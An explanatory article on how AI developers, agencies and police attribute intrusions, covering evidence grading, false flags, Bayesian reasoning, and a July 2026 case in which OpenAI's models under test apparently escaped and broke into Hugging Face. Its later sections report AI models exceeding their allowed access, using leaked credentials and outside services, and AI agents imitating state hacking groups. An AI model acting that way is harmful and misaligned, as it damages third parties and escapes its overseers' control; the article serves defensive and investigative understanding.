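# How AI developers, intelligence agencies and law enforcement work out who was behind an intrusion

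## What does it mean to attribute an intrusion, and why would an AI developer need a government to do it?

An intrusion is unauthorised access to a computer system, whether or not the intruder takes anything. Attributing it means judging who was behind it. Police forces, intelligence agencies, private security firms and victims all do this, and they can misunderstand each other because "who" may mean different things. It may mean the machine the intruder used, the person or group operating that machine, or the organisation or state the operator worked for. An analyst can identify one of these and know almost nothing about another.

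Suppose security staff at an AI developer find that someone logged in over the weekend with an engineer's password and copied 40 gigabytes of training code to an outside server. The network logs contain the server's address, and a public register lists it under a hosting company in Rotterdam that rents out machines by the hour, so the developer has identified the machine. The intruder also left behind a small program for moving files. A security firm that the developer calls in had found the same program, with the same misspelt folder name, at two chip designers the year before. The firm files all three break-ins under one activity cluster, a set of intrusions that analysts treat as the work of one group because their traces overlap. That group is probably the operator, but groups sell and copy each other's tools, and someone could have planted the misspelling as a false flag, a trace meant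 to make an intrusion look like another party's work. The developer has no idea who the sponsor is. The group might work for a foreign ministry or a competitor, or it might steal first and look for a buyer afterwards.

Analysts usually attach a confidence level (low, moderate or high) to a judgement like this one. It rates how good the evidence is, not how probable the conclusion is. The security firm could write that the group was "probably" responsible but hold that view with only moderate confidence, because the evidence depends so heavily on a single shared program. Public attribution, which means naming the responsible party in a published statement, an indictment or a sanctions notice, is a separate decision, and a victim may know a good deal about its attacker without ever naming it publicly.

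### What an intruder would come for

The most valuable thing an AI developer owns is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. According to Zougkalas (2026), in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*, a thief gains much of the value of a system that took billions of dollars to build, and can use it without the developer's restrictions. This unrestricted use is the main reason a government would care about what might otherwise pass for industrial espionage. A developer can cut off a customer who misuses its model, but it can't cut off someone running a stolen copy.

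Training methods are easier to steal than weights, whose bulk gives defenders something to watch for. The code, the choice of data and the record of failed experiments would all help a rival build its next model, and a departing employee could remember much of this or carry it out on a memory stick. Some developers now also hold unpublished research that a foreign intelligence service would want for its own sake. The US National Security Agency warned on 2 December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies threaten cryptographic systems. Faisal (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that an adversary that stole those discoveries could in theory read large amounts of sensitive data. The agency believes that adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic to decrypt when they can.

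Credentials are a less valuable target. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to a few contractors at data-labelling firms who had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the string of characters that lets a program use a model. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, in The Next Web, this route was open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. The contractors did not take any model weights or reach customer data.

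Even so, such access can be valuable. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worried most that someone might have used the key for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. AI developers treat large-scale distillation of their models as theft. Anthropic estimates that a successful attack needs roughly 10,000 transcripts, which is not many for a program running around the clock. A distiller may use false customer accounts instead of breaking in, but the developer still has to work out who runs the accounts and on whose behalf.

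Customer data is the last item on the list. Businesses give AI models their source code and contracts, and attackers can also use a stolen account to get into the customer's own network. The security blog ai.rud.is noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic has seen attackers use compromised accounts and keys against the customer's systems and staff, and that it caught several of them only by looking across many requests over time.

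### Why it matters who it was

Some of the work after an intrusion is the same whoever did it. The hypothetical developer has to lock the engineer's account and change its passwords, and it can do both right away without any idea who was responsible. But what it does in the following weeks depends heavily on who sponsored the intrusion.

If the group is a criminal gang that plans to sell the code, the sale is the urgent concern. The developer should expect an extortion demand and watch the forums where stolen data is traded, while the police try to seize servers and arrest people before the files spread. If a rival company paid for the theft, the developer's lawyers can sue over trade secrets and ask a court to stop the rival from using the code. To do so, they need evidence that connects the operator to the rival and will withstand challenge by an opposing expert, which a misspelt folder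 name would not.

A foreign intelligence service is the hardest of the three to act against. Its officers are unlikely to appear in court, and a service that wanted the training code will probably want the finished model later. The developer has to assume that the service has other ways in that the developer hasn't found, possibly including a member of staff. The state largely decides how to respond, and it can impose sanctions, indict officers it may never catch, protest through diplomats or act in secret.

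Misidentifying an intruder can have serious consequences. A developer that mistakes a spy for a thief may close one account and assume the incident is over, while a government that makes the opposite mistake may accuse another country of something it did not do.

Sometimes the answer is none of the three. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of a Claude model, as CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). According to Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, they did it as part of a bug-hunting programme, in which outsiders look for flaws so that a company can fix them. The same actions by someone else would have been a matter for the police. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test and reached the production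 systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic gave this episode as its reason for re-examining its own tests in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

### How exposed the developers are

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers, including China's. According to Faisal's account of the story, two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The scale grades how well a developer can protect its model weights from theft or tampering, whether digital or physical. A developer at level 3 can keep out cybercrime syndicates and other groups without state backing, while levels 4 and 5 describe defences against state-backed attackers.

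Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined how well the two developers protect themselves, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at level 3. Rosen's remedies include isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving employees less access. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, observes that all of these could slow the development of new models. That may partly explain why the companies have not done more. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, thinks the law should require more of them.

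Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This objection has some force, because an assessor without that access may miss undisclosed controls as well as weaknesses, so the difference between "at" and "just below" level 3 deserves little weight. The objection does much less to rebut the claim about states, because Anthropic had already conceded that claim. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic described the security measures of its own ASL-3 standard, which is separate from RAND's level 3, as protecting model weights against non-state threats.

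Anthropic was more explicit in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. According to ai.rud.is's summary of the relevant appendix, the ASL-3 protections cover criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate espionage. They do not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine several zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets that higher standard, though it says it is investing heavily to reach it. The appendix lists ten controls, including limits on how much data can leave the network and a rule that two people must approve access to weights, but Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them, so outsiders can't tell how well the controls work.

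Anthropic also expects the problem to grow. New computing capacity is coming online at providers whose security varies, and attackers are improving faster than defences. As developers check their customers more strictly and make distillation harder, stealing the weights also becomes a more attractive way to get an unrestricted model.

The public evidence about OpenAI is weaker, consisting only of the newspaper's two unnamed sources and Rosen, and Reuters could not independently confirm the report. Still, nothing suggests that OpenAI is better protected than Anthropic, and Anthropic's statement about frontier developers also applies to OpenAI.

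The Hacktron break-in is a good reason not to assume that a state was behind an intrusion just because the developer's defences stop criminals but not states. A RAND level concerns the security of the model weights, and an intruder who wants credentials or customer records may never encounter the defences that earned the rating.

The technical skill shown in an intrusion has also become weaker evidence that a state, rather than a criminal, was behind it. In September 2026 the security news site CyberScoop reported Anthropic's finding that AI had removed the skill advantage that once set state hackers apart from lone criminals. In November 2025 Anthropic had described a suspected state campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By the time of its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), it was seeing the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated,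 from state services to individuals, and anyone could download software that reproduced much of it. These cases all involve misuse of Claude, so they would not include a state service that avoids American models, and some state operations may well still be beyond a criminal gang's ability.

### Who knows what

The developer knows its own systems better than any agency does. Its staff can see from the logs which account opened which file and where the data went, and they may recognize activity that doesn't fit the account's owner, such as a Sunday login by an engineer who never works on Sundays. They also know what the stolen files are worth and who would have a use for them, which can be a clue to the sponsor.

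That knowledge has gaps even within the company, because a log holds only what someone decided to record. Anthropic's August report describes an incident in which an AI agent deleted a large number of computing jobs while working for an employee whose AI use the company did not log. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but as ai.rud.is notes, the company cannot confirm this without a record to check. No outsider was involved, but an intruder whose activity went unlogged in the same way would have left investigators just as little evidence.

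A developer can see very little of an intrusion beyond its own systems. In the invented case, it can trace the intruder only as far as the server in Rotterdam. Someone rented that server, paid for it and logged in to it from somewhere else. The hosting company probably has records of all three, but it can refuse to share them with the developer.

A government can obtain evidence that a developer can't. It can compel hosting companies, email providers and payment firms to hand over records, though which agency may do so, and under what law, differs between the United States and the United Kingdom. If the company is abroad, the government can ask the authorities there to act. A government also collects foreign intelligence. Its services may already be reading the group's messages, or have a source in the ministry that pays the group, and this evidence can identify a sponsor when nothing on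 the victim's network would. A government also hears from many victims, including some who never tell the public. If the developer passes on an indicator, a technical trace such as an address, a file or an account name, an agency can search for it in other victims' records and perhaps find a break-in where the intruder was careless.

Private security firms also make such comparisons across their own clients, which is how the hypothetical developer identified a likely operator. A company can often identify the machine by itself and the operator with hired help. To identify the sponsor, it will usually need either records it has no power to demand or intelligence it cannot lawfully collect. Even a government with those powers may not know who the sponsor was. It also does not normally hold the victim's logs, so it has to get them from the victim while they still exist.

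Unlike most victims, an AI developer may hold a record of the attackers' instructions, if they ran their operation through its commercial model. Hacktron's researchers used a Claude model against OpenAI, so OpenAI's competitor Anthropic may have held some of the evidence of the break-in. Neither company could compel the other to share such records, but a court could.

The government also has to share information with developers. Rosen argues that AI companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and specialised help from the US government. A developer might learn from an assessment which foreign group is interested in it and how that group tends to get in, before detecting any intrusion. But its staff need a security clearance to read one, which is official permission to receive classified information up to a set level.

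## How do investigators get from traces to a culprit?

Investigators usually begin with one or two indicators, such as the address of the server in Rotterdam, and use them to find more evidence. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) distinguish three kinds of indicator. Atomic indicators are single items, such as an internet address or an email address. Computed indicators are the results of calculations. The most common is a hash, a short code calculated from a file, which stays the same as long as the file does. Behavioural indicators are patterns of actions, such as repeatedly emailing junior staff in one style and then logging in remotely to other machines on the network.

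After each match, investigators ask how the intruder got in, which machines it moved between and what it was looking for. They can sometimes find the last answer in the malware itself. Malware from one espionage operation that came to light in 2014 contained the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue".

Rid and Buchanan, who interviewed analysts in companies and governments, split the work into three layers. Technical staff establish how the intrusion happened. Analysts then combine those findings with political and other background to form competing hypotheses about what sort of operation it was, and senior officials judge who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from one layer to the next, because investigators can tell from a log which program ran but not why somebody wanted the files. The work can also start at the top layer, since an intelligence service may hear of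 an operation before the victim notices it.

### From traces to a cluster

Analysts can compare two intrusions more easily if they record both in the same form. A widely used one comes from Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz (2013), in *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis*, a technical report for the US Department of Defense. Its basic unit is the event, a single step in an intrusion, in which an adversary uses a capability over some infrastructure against a victim. "Capability" covers tools and techniques, and "infrastructure" covers the servers, addresses and accounts that carry them. Written out, an event is a list of pairs:

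E = ⟨⟨adversary, c₁⟩, ⟨capability, c₂⟩, ⟨infrastructure, c₃⟩, ⟨victim, c₄⟩, …⟩

Each c is the analyst's confidence in that entry, on whatever scale the organisation prefers. The remaining pairs record details such as the time, the phase of the attack and its result. The adversary entry is usually blank at first.

The four main features form a diamond with five lines between them, but no line directly connects the victim to the adversary. An analyst who starts with the victim has to go through the tools or the infrastructure. Caltagirone and colleagues call this move pivoting. In the invented case, the security firm pivots from the developer to the file-moving program, from the program to the two chip designers, and from them to any other servers the intruder used there. An extended version of the model links the adversary to the victim through the adversary's motive for choosing that victim.

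Analysts arrange the events at one victim into a sequence, called a thread, then group similar events and threads from different victims into an activity cluster. They rely partly on judgement to decide where a cluster ends. Rid and Buchanan found that methods differ across the industry, so one firm may see a single large campaign where another sees two small ones.

Unit 42, the threat research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published its rules for attributing intrusions in July 2025 as its Attribution Framework. It prefers to have at least two related events before it opens a cluster of activity, and the analyst must write down why the link is more than coincidence. The analyst does not need to know who is responsible at this stage. Unit 42 normally watches the activity for at least six months before it treats a cluster as the work of one actor and gives it a temporary group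 name. A permanent name requires high confidence, the agreement of a review board, and several pieces of evidence for each corner of the Diamond Model (adversary, infrastructure, capability and victim).

Six months is a long wait for a company that has just had its training code stolen. The firm can shorten the wait if a major incident yields an unusual amount of good data. Otherwise, a victim is most likely to get a quick answer if the intruder matches a group that somebody already tracks.

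### What each kind of evidence is worth

A match may be a coincidence, or an intruder may have arranged it. The traces below are ordered from easiest to hardest to fake. Rid and Buchanan regard working hours and language as easy to fake. The rest of the order is a judgement, and a determined forger could prove parts of it wrong.

| Evidence | What a forger would need | Where investigators find it |
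|---|---|---|
| Language | Some foreign words, or a changed computer setting | Malware, emails |
| Working hours | A timetable | Victim's logs, file timestamps |
| Tools and techniques | A copy of the tool, or a published account of the group's habits | Victim's machines |
| Servers | An address the other group has given up, or control of one it still uses | Victim's logs, hosting companies |
| Choice of target | Time to spend on victims of no use to the forger | Comparison across many victims |
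| Online accounts | The other group's password, or years of posts in its name | Forums, email providers |
| Payments | Use of the other group's payment account | Hosting companies, payment firms |
| Human and signals intelligence | A source who lies convincingly, or staged talk on a line that the forger knows someone is tapping | Intelligence services |

Human intelligence comes from people whom a service has recruited, and signals intelligence from intercepted communications.

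Investigators still use clues that are easy to fake. When US prosecutors indicted five Chinese army officers in 2014, they pointed out that the hackers' control servers were active during Shanghai office hours, with a drop in activity at lunchtime. The same year, the Russian security firm Kaspersky described Careto, malware whose makers had worked on computers with Spanish settings and used slang that a foreigner would be unlikely to know. Anyone could copy the working hours, and a forger could have got the slang from a Spanish-speaking colleague.

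A tool is stronger evidence of who was behind an intrusion if few people have it. Researchers were reasonably certain that the makers of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, also wrote a spying program called Duqu, because the two shared important code that was not widely available. But an intruder who runs a private tool on a victim's machine may leave a copy behind, which the victim and anyone it shares the file with can then reuse.

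A culprit's genuine mistakes can be more useful than any of this evidence. The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, used the same username to advertise the site and to ask for technical help, and his request for help included an email address containing his real name.

Evidence that is hard to fake may still not narrow the list of suspects much. Stolen card numbers suggest criminals and stolen military plans suggest an intelligence agency, but a state, a competitor or an extortionist could all want the weights of a leading AI model.

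### Olympic Destroyer

The best-documented false flag is in Olympic Destroyer, malware that wiped computers during the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, in February 2018. According to Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game*, it hit the Games' network, the French IT company Atos, a supplier of ski-resort software and two resort hotels. Several security firms noticed that it resembled malware from Chinese groups and from Lazarus, a North Korean group. The intelligence company Recorded Future, in *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed*, suspected that the mixture of borrowed code was meant to confuse researchers.

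One resemblance, in the Rich header, looked much stronger than the others. Microsoft's programming tools write this hidden block of data into the programs they build, and it lists the tools and parts used. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to one in a known Lazarus program, which suggested that the same people had built both on the same system.

What Kaspersky's analysts saw on a server at one of the hotels did not fit Lazarus, and neither did the motive, so they checked the header against the program itself, according to the company's research blog, Securelist. The header listed Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's programming tools. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that version was current, and its start-up code could only have come from the 2010 version. When the analysts built a nearly identical program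 with the 2010 tools, they got a completely different header, which showed that somebody had copied the Lazarus header into the file.

They also found a second copy of the wiper, which someone had uploaded to a malware-scanning service from France. Its timestamp was 10:42 on 9 February, less than two hours after the attack on the hotels, and it lacked the original's sixty-minute delay before shutting a computer down. It also had its genuine header. Kaspersky thinks the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to forge it.

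Accounts differ on whether the forged header initially misled investigators. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* describes a preliminary conclusion that Lazarus was responsible, which the visit to South Korea overturned. Securelist's account says the match felt like a false flag from the beginning. The forgery failed because the header conflicted with unaltered parts of the file. A more careful forger would have changed those parts too, and case studies of forgeries include only the ones that were detected.

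Exposing the forgery did not identify the attacker or even strictly clear Lazarus, since a group could in principle plant a clumsy forgery of its own work. Kaspersky's Vitaly Kamluk told reporters that attribution was "getting impossible" (The Japan Times, *Olympics hack highlights emerging false flags threat*, 2018). The British government blamed Russia in October 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack. Its statement is listed as a source in CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, an entry in a legal reference work from a NATO-accredited research centre.

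### Testing each trace against every explanation

Olympic Destroyer is a good reason to include an imitator among the suspects from the start. In a method called analysis of competing hypotheses, intelligence analysts list the plausible explanations and ask how likely each trace would be under each one. Even a striking trace doesn't help them choose between explanations if it is equally likely under all of them. The method is meant to stop analysts from collecting support for the explanation they already favour. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who trace an attack on the state oil company to a few local Shia activists, then assume without good evidence that Iran gave the orders.

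This example uses invented numbers to show the reasoning. Suppose the security firm believes that group A, which was behind the chip-designer break-ins, works for a state. Before looking at the tools, the investigators give A a 40% probability of being the culprit, an imitator of A 10% and a criminal gang 50%. They then identify the file-moving program as one of A's tools. They judge that they would find it in 60% of intrusions by A, 50% of those by an imitator and 6% of those by a gang, which might have bought or stumbled on a copy. To get the new probabilities, they multiply each starting probability by the matching likelihood and rescale the results to add up to 100%.

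Later the police get the hosting company's records, which show that whoever rented the Rotterdam server paid from an account A had used in an earlier campaign. The investigators estimate the chance of such a match at 0.30 if A was responsible, 0.02 if it was an imitator and 0.005 if it was a gang, and repeat the calculation.

| | State group A | Imitator of A | Criminal gang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
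| Likelihood of the tool | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Product | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| **Probability after the tool** | **75%** | **16%** | **9%** |
| Likelihood of the payment match | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Product | 0.2250 | 0.0031 | 0.0005 |
| **Probability after both** | **98%** | **1.4%** | **0.2%** |

The tool makes the gang hypothesis much less likely, but it raises the imitator's probability from 10% to 16%, because an imitator would very likely use A's tool. The odds of A against the imitator barely change, from 4:1 to 4.8:1. More evidence that an imitator could copy just as easily would also do little to separate the two. But the payment match is fifteen times as likely under A as under an imitator, so it raises the odds to 72:1.

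A developer that never sees the payment record stays 75% confident that A was behind the intrusion, however well it analyses its own logs, while an agency that has the record can be 98% confident. If the agency tells the developer only that it agrees, the developer may reasonably become more confident, but it is relying on the agency's judgement and cannot check it.

Multiplying the likelihoods is valid only if the two traces are independent under each hypothesis. If an imitator did it, for example, finding the tool must not change the chance of finding the payment match. But it easily could, because an imitator might have got the tool by breaking into one of A's servers and found the login for the payment account there too. If that raises the likelihood of the payment match under the imitator hypothesis from 0.02 to 0.20, the final probabilities are 88% for A and 12% for the imitator. If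 it raises the likelihood to 0.30, the same as for A, the odds of A against the imitator return to 4.8 to 1, and the payment record only rules out the gang.

Double counting is a more ordinary version of the same error. Two security firms might each report finding A's tool when both are describing the same file. An investigator who treats the reports as separate evidence raises the probability that A was responsible from 75% to 84%, even though the second report adds no new evidence.

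### Scoring schemes

Analysts rarely have figures this definite and usually state their conclusions in words such as "likely". Some security firms now grade the evidence instead. Unit 42 uses the Admiralty System, which gives each item a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 (confirmed) to 6 (impossible to judge) for the credibility of the information. An internet address starts at 4, "doubtfully true", because addresses are reassigned quickly and many unrelated services can share one. An analyst can improve the grade, for example if the address is written into the malware and the malware is contacting it.

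In a worked case from September 2025, Unit 42 tied a spying program called Bookworm to Stately Taurus, a Chinese espionage group. Its best evidence was a folder path from a developer's computer that also appeared in ToneShell, a tool that researchers had seen only Stately Taurus use. The timestamps on the two programs were eight weeks apart. The path scored A2, shared internet addresses A4, and a freely available hacking toolkit A5. The total score was 58.4, and any total above 32 counts as high confidence, while any below 8 counts as low.

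The link is persuasive because a forger would have had to match the developer's path, the servers and years of attacks on governments in South-East Asia. The score of 58.4 adds less. Unit 42 keeps its formula secret, so outsiders can't tell how the grades produce that score, or whether enough weak items would also pass 32. The second grade also confuses whether evidence is true with how strongly it points to a suspect. The free toolkit got a 5, which means "improbable" on the official scale, because so many other groups use it, though nobody doubts that it was there. The total measures support for one suspect, and Unit 42 checks for false flags and contradictory evidence separately.

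The *Threat Attribution Framework* from TrendAI, a unit of the security company Trend Micro, addresses some of this. Its second scale covers how strongly an item connects to the actor. A custom program for loading malware scores A2, a username that recurs across forums B2 and a lone internet address D4, and analysts may not adjust these scores in individual cases. This makes analysts more consistent, but it ignores context that would make an address stronger evidence. Analysts must also build the strongest alternative explanation they can, and they cannot raise their confidence until evidence rules it out. In the invented case, this rule would stop the developer from becoming more confident after finding the tool, but would let the agency do so after finding the payment.

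### From a cluster to people and a sponsor

Once investigators have grouped intrusions into a cluster, they still have to work out who was behind them. They may have to identify an individual hacker first and then find out who employs that person. In a conventional military attack, a state can often identify the military responsible without identifying any individual, because soldiers wear uniforms and aircraft carry markings.

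In 2014 the security firm CrowdStrike linked a group it called Putter Panda to a Chinese army signals intelligence unit. Its researcher Nathaniel Hartley noticed the username "cpyy" across several intrusions and used registration records to connect it to a man named Chen Ping. Chen's online photo album had a folder labelled "office", with pictures of military hats and of buildings that Hartley traced to the unit's headquarters in Shanghai. Rid and Buchanan found the case convincing, but noted that two other leading firms, FireEye and Kaspersky, were more sceptical of this kind of research into personas.

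Even an operator's name may not reveal the sponsor. Caltagirone and colleagues point out that a sponsor with money can direct several operators who each have their own tools and servers, so two clusters may have the same sponsor. The sponsor is much less certain when the operator is a freelancer than when the operator is an army officer at an army address.

Intelligence agencies have the greatest advantage in combining digital evidence with other kinds of source. In 1998 US investigators discovered Moonlight Maze, a long series of thefts from the Defense Department, NASA, universities and others. A military task force began with the FBI's digital evidence, then added intercepted communications and human sources. It also checked old overhead images of suspect buildings to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. Together these sources let the investigators attribute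 the thefts to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states can draw on enough kinds of source to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty. But Rid and Buchanan had to rely mostly on what companies had published, and the most convincing evidence in those cases came from intruders' mistakes. Their examples therefore probably make careful attackers look easier to catch than they are.

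### Automated attribution

Software already does much of the sorting. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) lists programs that extract the names of groups and malware from reports, link servers through their registration records, and profile programmers by how they name variables. *AURA* (2025) uses a team of AI agents to look up threat intelligence and reason about who was responsible.

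*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Mezzi and colleagues in which language models gave inconsistent and overconfident attributions, especially where labelled examples were scarce. Those models are now out of date, and newer ones may well do better. The scarcity is harder to fix because few intrusions end in a confession or a conviction. Most of the "right answers" available for training or testing are therefore the conclusions of earlier analysts, and a system that reproduces them may be reproducing their errors. Rid and Buchanan argued in 2014 that no technical routine could ever fully automate attribution, because it needs human skill and experience. That reason looks weaker now, but even a better model can't use evidence it hasn't been given, such as a payment record.

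### When an AI agent carries out the intrusion

AI also makes imitation easier. Balassone and colleagues gave one model, Claude Opus 4.6, the published profiles of five state hacking groups (three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean) and had it attack practice networks defended by other AI agents. They compared its techniques with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods and the groups that use them. The model won all ten runs on an ordinary company network. In those runs, the share of its observed techniques that appeared in the profile of the group it was imitating ranged from 55% for North Korea's Lazarus to 80% for Russia's APT29.

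All five groups opened with the same moves. Differences appeared only later, and they hardly appeared at all in ten runs on a better-segmented military network, where the defences mostly held. A defender who stops an intruder early may therefore learn very little about who it was.

The researchers conclude that such agents fundamentally undermine attribution by technique, which goes somewhat beyond what the experiment showed. Many techniques appear in several groups' profiles, so an intruder imitating nobody would also score some matches. The study measured overlap with the profiles, not whether a human analyst would name the wrong group. Unlike several of the real groups, the agents wrote no custom malware and made little effort to hide their traces. Several of the researchers also work for Alias Robotics, which supplies AI security agents of this kind. Still, the techniques came from public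 profiles, and a serious imitator could add stolen tools.

Suppose, in the earlier calculation, that A is so easy to imitate that the investigators start with A and the imitator at 0.25 each, and the gang still at 0.50. The evidence from the tool then puts A at 49% and the imitator at 41%, which is barely an attribution. With the payment match, A still reaches 94%.

The experiment compared only techniques, so the argument about working hours and language rests on reasoning. An agent can work through the night, so the times in a victim's logs need not match anyone's office hours. The person directing it may still give instructions between nine and five, but only the company running the model would see that. Models also write fluently in many languages, which removes the odd grammar that used to give authors away, and they can produce odd grammar on request. Code written by a model may reflect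 the model's style more than that of the person who asked for it.

If the attackers use a commercial model, its vendor may hold some of the evidence, as Anthropic may have done in the Hacktron case. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that this evidence is hard to connect to an attack because the victim can't see the attackers' account and the vendor may not know that an attack is under way. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the connection emerged only when the victim's findings were put together with OpenAI's.

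Chocron and colleagues propose making the connection deliberately. The police, or another authorised body, place distinctive text where the agent will read it, such as a made-up reference code in a support message. The agent passes the text to its model, and the model's vendor searches a short stretch of its logs for the code to find the account. This worked almost perfectly in their tests when the agent's owner was not trying to evade it. An attacker could filter out strange codes, so the researchers also developed markers made of something the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of subject and page layout, so that removing the marker spoils the agent's work.

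A vendor's logs are hard for an intruder to alter, which would put them near the payment records in the ranking. But the account may be stolen or under a false name, in which case the investigators have found only another machine-level clue. The method also needs an agent that is still active and reading something the authorities control. And it doesn't work against attackers who run a model on their own hardware, as someone who stole a developer's weights could.

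## What did the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face show about finding the attacker?

Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, stopped an intrusion into its production systems on 13 July 2026 and disclosed it three days later. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system ran the whole operation over a weekend, issuing many thousands of commands from short-lived computing environments and relaying its instructions through ordinary public web services. By the time of the disclosure, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, but it could not say whose agent it was.

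The agent seemed to use a type of harness (the software through which a model runs commands and reads the results) that security researchers use, but Hugging Face could not tell which model was behind it. It might have been a commercial model whose restrictions someone had bypassed through prompting, or a freely downloadable one with no restrictions. It was reasonable to suspect criminals. Fortune (2026) reported on 20 July that the security company Sysdig had documented ransomware that an AI agent ran by itself, and then a new version that targeted trained models on company networks.

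OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, had already written to the company on 17 July to ask whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research network, and staff traced it to a test of OpenAI's own models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI later wrote in a technical report that nothing had yet connected this activity to Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the models had left in an account on an outside storage service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them.

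Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because the intruder had taken them. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. Willison (2026) reconstructed the sequence from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. He pointed out that OpenAI learned of its role only by making this request. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

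### What each match was worth

Credentials of this kind are long strings, and two people will not come up with the same one by chance, so the match suggested that whoever filled the storage account had either taken the credentials from Hugging Face or got them from the same place as the intruder. The second explanation was plausible because OpenAI's models had started out with 14 Hugging Face user credentials that they found in a public dataset, where anyone else could have found them too. Secrets taken from inside Hugging Face's production systems would have been much stronger evidence. OpenAI's account does not specify which kind the two revoked credentials were, and OpenAI concluded from them only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident.

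Hugging Face could not have made this match alone, because it knew what the intruder had stolen but not where the stolen copies were. The police could have searched for the credentials at a particular company, but only once they had a reason to pick that company.

The server name was a better lead for an outsider. It belonged to OpenAI's copy of Artifactory, a program that stores software packages for other machines to fetch. Hugging Face could have looked up the name's owner and sent an email without police help. Neither company's account gives the date Hugging Face found the name or recognised it as OpenAI's. If Hugging Face had recognised the name by 17 July, when OpenAI wrote to ask about its data, the two companies could have solved the case three days earlier.

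Even so, the name alone would not have shown that OpenAI was responsible. An intruder could have planted it, or broken into OpenAI first and used its server to reach Hugging Face. An investigator who found the name on 16 July might well have thought OpenAI was another victim.

The storage account's records were the natural thing for police to demand. The account was on a platform that OpenAI calls "Organization 1". Hugging Face could not see who was logging in to it, but Organization 1 presumably could. The customer's name would have pointed to the wrong person, because the account belonged to an ordinary user whose credential had leaked on to the internet. The models had been using the account since 9 July to store stolen credentials and attack code. The IP addresses behind the logins would have been more useful, though they too might have led only to another machine that belonged to someone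 else.

The models had used such a machine on Modal, a cloud computing service, as their base for the attack. In a statement to Reuters, reproduced by Willison (2026), Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, said a customer had left open a service that let anyone on the internet run code. The customer's name would again have identified somebody with no part in the intrusion. By 28 July, OpenAI (2026) had found four accounts on four outside services that its models had used during the incident, one as a relay and staging point, one for storage and two only to read data. The models had also used paste sites, screenshot services and other public web tools. The police might have needed several rounds of demands to trace the activity through these services, and some of the companies might not have kept the records. OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the intrusion to the models within a day of sharing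 what they knew.

All three matches together were still consistent with OpenAI being innocent, because an outside hacker could have broken into both companies and kept what they stole in one storage account. That hacker would have had Hugging Face's credentials and could easily have left an OpenAI server name behind. The matches showed that the two companies were dealing with one incident. Identifying who had carried it out required OpenAI's records of its own test runs, which showed the models planning and issuing the commands.

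Only OpenAI had those records. A search of customer accounts at commercial AI companies would probably have missed the attacker, because these models were running inside OpenAI's research environment, and the one that carried out most of the intrusion had never been on sale. A court could have ordered OpenAI to produce the records, but investigators would first have needed grounds to suspect the company, and their best evidence was the server name.

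### How far the victim got by itself

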